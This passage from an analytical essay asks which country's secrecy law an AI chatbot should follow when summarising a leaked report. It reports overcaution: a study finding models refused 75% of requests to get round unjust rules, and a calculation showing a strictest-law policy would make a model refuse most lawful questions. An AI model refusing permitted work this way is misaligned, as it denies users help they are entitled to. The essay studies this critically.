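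O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent unsure of the law might predict how a court would rule. Courts in the ministry's country and the newspaper's country would probably rule in opposite ways, so the agent would first have to determine which court's ruling to predict. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) likens a model to a judge who extends past decisions to a new case. This comparison also leaves open which country's law applies, because a chatbot, unlike a judge, doesn't belong to one country's courts.

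Secrecy laws also show why a model should not apply every statute as written. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some scholars at the workshop worry about perfect enforcement. People resent it even for laws they support, and automation can strictly enforce rules that legislators never expected anyone to apply that way. A model that applied the American Espionage Act literally might refuse to help millions of readers whom prosecutors leave alone.

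O'Keefe and colleagues do not want perfect obedience to the law either. They would start with core parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and they expect that agents should sometimes take legal risks. Starting with those core parts may not exclude much secrecy law, because many countries treat disclosing secrets as a serious crime. Their research agenda has ten questions, including which laws an agent should obey and how strictly, but none on how to choose between countries' laws.

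### Connecting factors and who chooses among them

Kolt and colleagues ask which country's law should apply and list several connecting factors: where the system operates, where its servers are, where the developer, deployer or user is, and where the people its actions affect are. They also ask who has the authority to choose among these factors (legislators, courts, developers or users) but don't answer.

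Kolt and colleagues suggest how a model could apply a choice of law once someone had made it. The model could use location data, account information or a contract that names a country, then look up the relevant law in a regularly updated database. They also want outsiders to be able to see which country's law a developer has chosen. Critics could then object if the choice were a bad one.

Lawyers have long experience choosing between countries' laws, but mostly in private disputes. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) distinguish which court may hear a case from which country's law it should apply. A French court, for example, may apply German law to a contract. The choice of law depends on connecting factors, such as where a person habitually lives or where damage occurred, which can be hard to interpret. In the radar case, the damage might occur in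 the ministry's country, where the radar is, or in the user's country, where someone reads the summary. Linna and Linna doubt that dividing the work among several AI agents would solve this, because each agent would still have to interpret the same ambiguous rules.

Secrecy offences differ from contracts because criminal courts generally do not convict people under another country's criminal law. A court in Hanoi would apply Vietnamese law or none. No judge chooses one from the secrecy laws that might cover a summary, and several can apply at once. A developer can use a connecting factor to choose which law to obey, but it remains subject to any others that apply.

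It therefore makes sense to check first whether each law covers the act. Buxbaum (2017), in *Determining the Territorial Scope of State Law in Conflict of Laws*, describes this approach in a proposed restatement of American conflict-of-laws rules, under which a court would not apply a statute to events outside its own stated scope. This would remove some apparent conflicts. For example, Britain's 1989 secrecy act would not apply if an American company summarised a British report for a reader in Ohio. The check would help much less with Hong Kong's 2020 security law, whose text covers offences committed abroad by non-residents.

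### One report and five countries

Suppose someone leaks the radar report from country A and a newspaper publishes it in country B. A user in country C asks a chatbot for a summary. The developer is American, and the server that handles the request is in country D.

Country A forbids anyone in the world to disclose its secrets, even after they have been published. Country B lets newspapers print them. Country C protects only its own secrets. American law mainly punishes the people who leak. Country D, an ally of A, protects information that A has shared with it in confidence. This includes the radar's performance figures but not the chapter on cost overruns.

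| Rule for choosing | Law applied | What the user in C gets | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's location | C | A full summary | The user travels to A |
| Developer's home | United States | Probably a full summary | The company moves abroad |
| Server's location | D | A summary without the performance figures | The company sends the request to another data centre |
| Affected state | A | A refusal | A declassifies the report |
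| Strictest law | A | A refusal | A repeals its ban and no other law forbids the summary |
| Human-rights floor | International standards as a limit on A's law | The cost chapter, and perhaps the figures | The report spreads more widely |

The server's location is the weakest basis for a rule. Companies may move requests between data centres to balance the load, so the same user could get the performance figures in the morning but not in the afternoon. A company could also put its servers wherever the law suited it.

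Following the law of the state affected by a leak would favour secrecy in almost every case, because that state is nearly always the one that wanted the information kept secret. The argument for this rule is that it seems fairer, since the affected state has the most to lose. Following the law of the place of publication would favour disclosure, because leakers can choose a country that allows publication.

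### The cost of following the strictest law

A company can avoid breaking any of these laws by applying the strictest rule on each question everywhere. The more countries it serves, the more questions its model must refuse. Suppose that 50 countries each bar 1% of questions, independently of the others. About 39.5% of questions (1 − 0.99^50) would then be barred in at least one country, and the model would have to refuse them for everyone.

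The model would refuse 39.5% of questions from a user in one of those countries instead of 1%, and about 97% of the refused questions would be lawful in the user's own country. If all 193 members of the United Nations were included, the model would refuse about 86% of questions.

Independence is a convenient assumption, not a realistic one. Nearly every country forbids helping someone build a nuclear weapon or distribute images of child abuse, and a question barred by all 50 countries counts only once. The next table supposes that part of each country's 1% is the same everywhere and the rest is independent:

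| Part of each country's ban that all 50 share | Questions barred everywhere under the strictest-law rule |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Half | 22.7% |
| Nine-tenths | 5.8% |
| All | 1% |

Different countries' bans on state secrets probably overlap less than their bans on most other subjects. Governments agree that bomb designs should be secret, but each country's law mainly protects that country's own documents. A ban on Vietnamese Party directives barely overlaps with one on British intelligence files. If the bans did not overlap at all, the total would be 50%, which is higher than for independent bans because those overlap a little by chance.

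On the other hand, far less than 1% of the questions people ask are about state secrets. Most countries make little effort to control what foreigners read, so a few strict governments would account for much of the loss. It would mainly affect people with a particular interest in those countries, such as journalists, exiles and historians.

### When refusing also breaks the law

Following the strictest law works only when the laws differ in strictness. It fails when one country requires what another forbids, as in a dispute over Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges, which involved state secrets.

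Section 106 of the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a foreign accounting firm that audits such a company to "produce the audit work papers" if the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asks for them. Chinese rules required these papers to stay in China, and firms needed official approval to send abroad any that contained state secrets. In 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the world's four largest accounting firms, and one other firm, for refusing to provide papers. The firms replied that Chinese law prevented them from handing the papers over.

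An SEC judge ruled against them in January 2014 and ordered a six-month ban on the four large affiliates. The judge had little sympathy for them because they had taken on American-listed clients knowing that they might be unable to satisfy both governments. The four firms appealed, then settled in 2015 for $500,000 each. China has since enacted a broader version of the prohibition. Article 36 of its 2021 Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving "data stored within the territory" to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval.

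If an AI agent at one of these firms had handled the SEC's request, sending the papers could have broken Chinese law, and refusing would have broken American law. Instructing the agent to obey the strictest law or to refuse illegal actions would not have helped, because refusing was itself illegal. The agent could only have passed the request to the firm's lawyers, who could not solve the problem either. American inspectors got access to audit papers only after the two countries' regulators reached an agreement in 2022, under the threat that Chinese companies would lose their American listings.

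Public chatbots rarely face this problem because hardly any law requires them to answer a question. A government could change that by forbidding developers to apply foreign secrecy rules to its residents, though none appears to have done so. The European Union's blocking statute of 1996 similarly forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, including some on Cuba and Iran. If country B passed such a law for secrecy rules, a developer could no longer protect itself by refusing everyone.

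### Human rights as a floor

A valid law can still be unjust. Kolt and colleagues think that a well-designed AI system would clearly not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, but they find less extreme cases harder. If a model chooses which laws to obey, it may weaken the principle that the law applies equally to everyone. They discuss, as one response, relying on international human rights where a country's own law violates them. For secrecy, these rights could set a minimum of information that no local law can remove from a model's answers.

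The obvious starting point is Article 19 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has more than 170 parties. The article protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information" of all kinds "regardless of frontiers". Governments may restrict this freedom for national security or certain other aims, but a restriction must be "provided by law" and "necessary". The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 2011 that states may not use secrecy laws to suppress information of legitimate public interest that does not harm national security, or to prosecute journalists and researchers for spreading it.

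A developer applying Article 19 to the radar report would have to decide whether A's law was clear and public, whether it really served national security, and whether withholding each part of the report was necessary. The Tshwane Principles of 2013 make the last decision easier. Under them, a government may keep the capabilities of its weapons and other military systems secret, but the public should have enough information, including budgets and audit reports, to understand security spending. The cost chapter should therefore be open. The performance figures could stay secret until the leak had spread so widely that secrecy no longer served a purpose.

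This result seems better than any in the table that depends only on location, because it reflects what is in the report. It also leaves A with a real right to secrecy, which a rule based on the user's or developer's location may not.

These standards have limited authority over developers. The covenant binds states, not companies. China has signed but never ratified it, and Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Singapore have not joined. The Tshwane Principles are not binding. Under the UN's 2011 guiding principles on business and human rights, companies facing conflicting requirements should look for ways to honour international rights, but citing those principles will not necessarily protect a company from a fine or its local staff from prison. Developers also seldom have the evidence to judge what is "necessary". The judges in the Afghan case disagreed about the danger even after the ministry had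 shown them confidential assessments.

Models may not apply such a floor well either. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested seven model families on invented cases in which users wanted help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models declined in 75% of responses, even though the requests raised no separate safety concern. They often discussed why a rule might not deserve obedience but still refused to help. A model told to follow local secrecy law unless the law is unjust might therefore rarely use the exception.

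*UDHRBench* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Fanar against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The models rarely endorsed an obvious violation, but they sometimes used reasoning that looked neutral or scientific to reach conclusions that the declaration rules out. The clearest failures concerned the bans on slavery and torture, which allow no exceptions. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does allow exceptions, and "national security" is a neutral-sounding reason that could lead a model to accept too much secrecy.

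### Local law, home law and editorial judgement

People who want models to follow the user's local law usually appeal to sovereignty. A country's residents live with the results of its secrecy law and, in a democracy, can vote to change it. On this view, an American company that ignores the law because it prefers its own values is deciding a question that belongs to those residents. Hotels, banks and newspapers follow local law when they operate abroad, and supporters of this approach see little reason to exempt chatbots.

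The argument is much weaker where residents have no say. O'Keefe and colleagues base the legitimacy of law on elected legislatures, independent courts and constitutional limits, and Kolt and colleagues also tie it to democratic societies under the rule of law. Neither argument does much to justify following a secrecy law that a ruling party wrote to protect itself. A developer that follows such a law helps the government keep information from the people with the strongest claim to it. But it could be presumptuous for a developer to decide which countries are democratic enough for their laws to deserve to be followed.

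Following the law of the developer's home country is practical because the courts there can usually enforce it. They can question the company's executives and order it to hand over documents, and the company cannot easily leave. Users everywhere would also get the same answers, which would make unjustified refusals easier to spot. Under this rule, American companies' models could usually discuss published leaks.

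However, following the law of the developer's home country would let the United States and China write most of the rules for the world's chatbots, and foreign users cannot vote in either country. American openness about leaks might not last, and it does not extend to everything. In June 2026 an American export order cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. A French cryptographer has little reason to welcome home-country law if the developer's country classifies cryptography.

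A developer might instead claim the same discretion as a publisher. Newspaper editors do not have to print everything the law allows. From a leaked report on a radar, they can print the chapter on costs but leave out the radar's range and the names of engineers who might be in danger. A developer could train its model to make similar judgements, much as Anthropic's constitution leaves them to Claude. This would deal with the details of a leak better than any rule about location.

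But a newspaper prints one edition that everyone can read, including its critics and rivals. A chatbot gives millions of private answers, and outsiders cannot easily compare them or find out why one leaves something out. Leading AI developers are also far fewer than newspapers, so a user whom one company refuses has fewer alternatives. Kolt and colleagues object that developers make important choices about their models' behaviour with little public scrutiny. A publisher also accepts legal responsibility for what it prints, and a developer that wants an editor's freedom should probably expect the same.

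A developer could combine these positions by ignoring laws that do not cover the request, following local law for local users unless it violates human rights, and using editorial judgement where the law leaves a choice. This seems more reasonable than relying on any one position, though a private company would still decide when a government's law violates human rights.

### Can models keep countries' laws apart?

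Whichever law a developer chose, its model would have to avoid confusing that law with another country's. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this with the laws of China, California and Germany. The benchmark has 6,149 questions on 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. Each question uses the same facts for all three jurisdictions and doesn't hint at the country. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent.

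The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, the model answers a question about one named country or state. In the second, it chooses the option with the right combination of conclusions for all three places. In the third, it matches a conclusion from a pool to each place, and the answer counts only if all three matches are correct. Scores in the last column also include credit for citing the right legal sources.

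| Model | One place | Right combination | All three matched | Matched, with credit for citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% | 34.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.8% | 86.6% | 30.4% | 14.3% |
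| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% | 8.0% |

Yang, Tan and colleagues conclude that models can learn the law of each place and still fail to match each conclusion to the right place. This is a serious problem for a chatbot that must choose among many countries' rules. The gap between Claude and Gemini suggests that developers can reduce it. Five of the seven models, including Alibaba's Qwen and two other Chinese models, had the most trouble with China.

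Part of the drop may come from the way the third task is set up. GPT-5.6 got China right in 47.6% of answers, California in 46.6% and Germany in 50.7%, and it got all three right in 43.7%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that it got all three wrong in at least 42% of answers. Swapping two places would still have left the third correct. The questions had also passed a check in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a DeepSeek model all had to agree on the answer. Newer versions of two of those models would be unlikely to fail more than half of the same kind of question for lack of legal knowledge. The instructions or the answer format may have caused the errors instead.

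The check removed questions on which the models disagreed, so it probably also made the first two tasks look easier than real legal questions. The benchmark always names the places involved, so the model never has to work out whose law applies.

Kolt and colleagues suggest giving models a legal database to consult. Yang, Tan and colleagues tried a similar approach, in which a search program found relevant laws and passed them to the model. This sometimes improved the answers but did little for the combined score for correct answers and citations. Extra training on the benchmark's own questions helped small models much more. Secrecy law would be harder to learn this way than contract law, because whether a leaked page is secret often depends on an official's decision that appears in no legal database.
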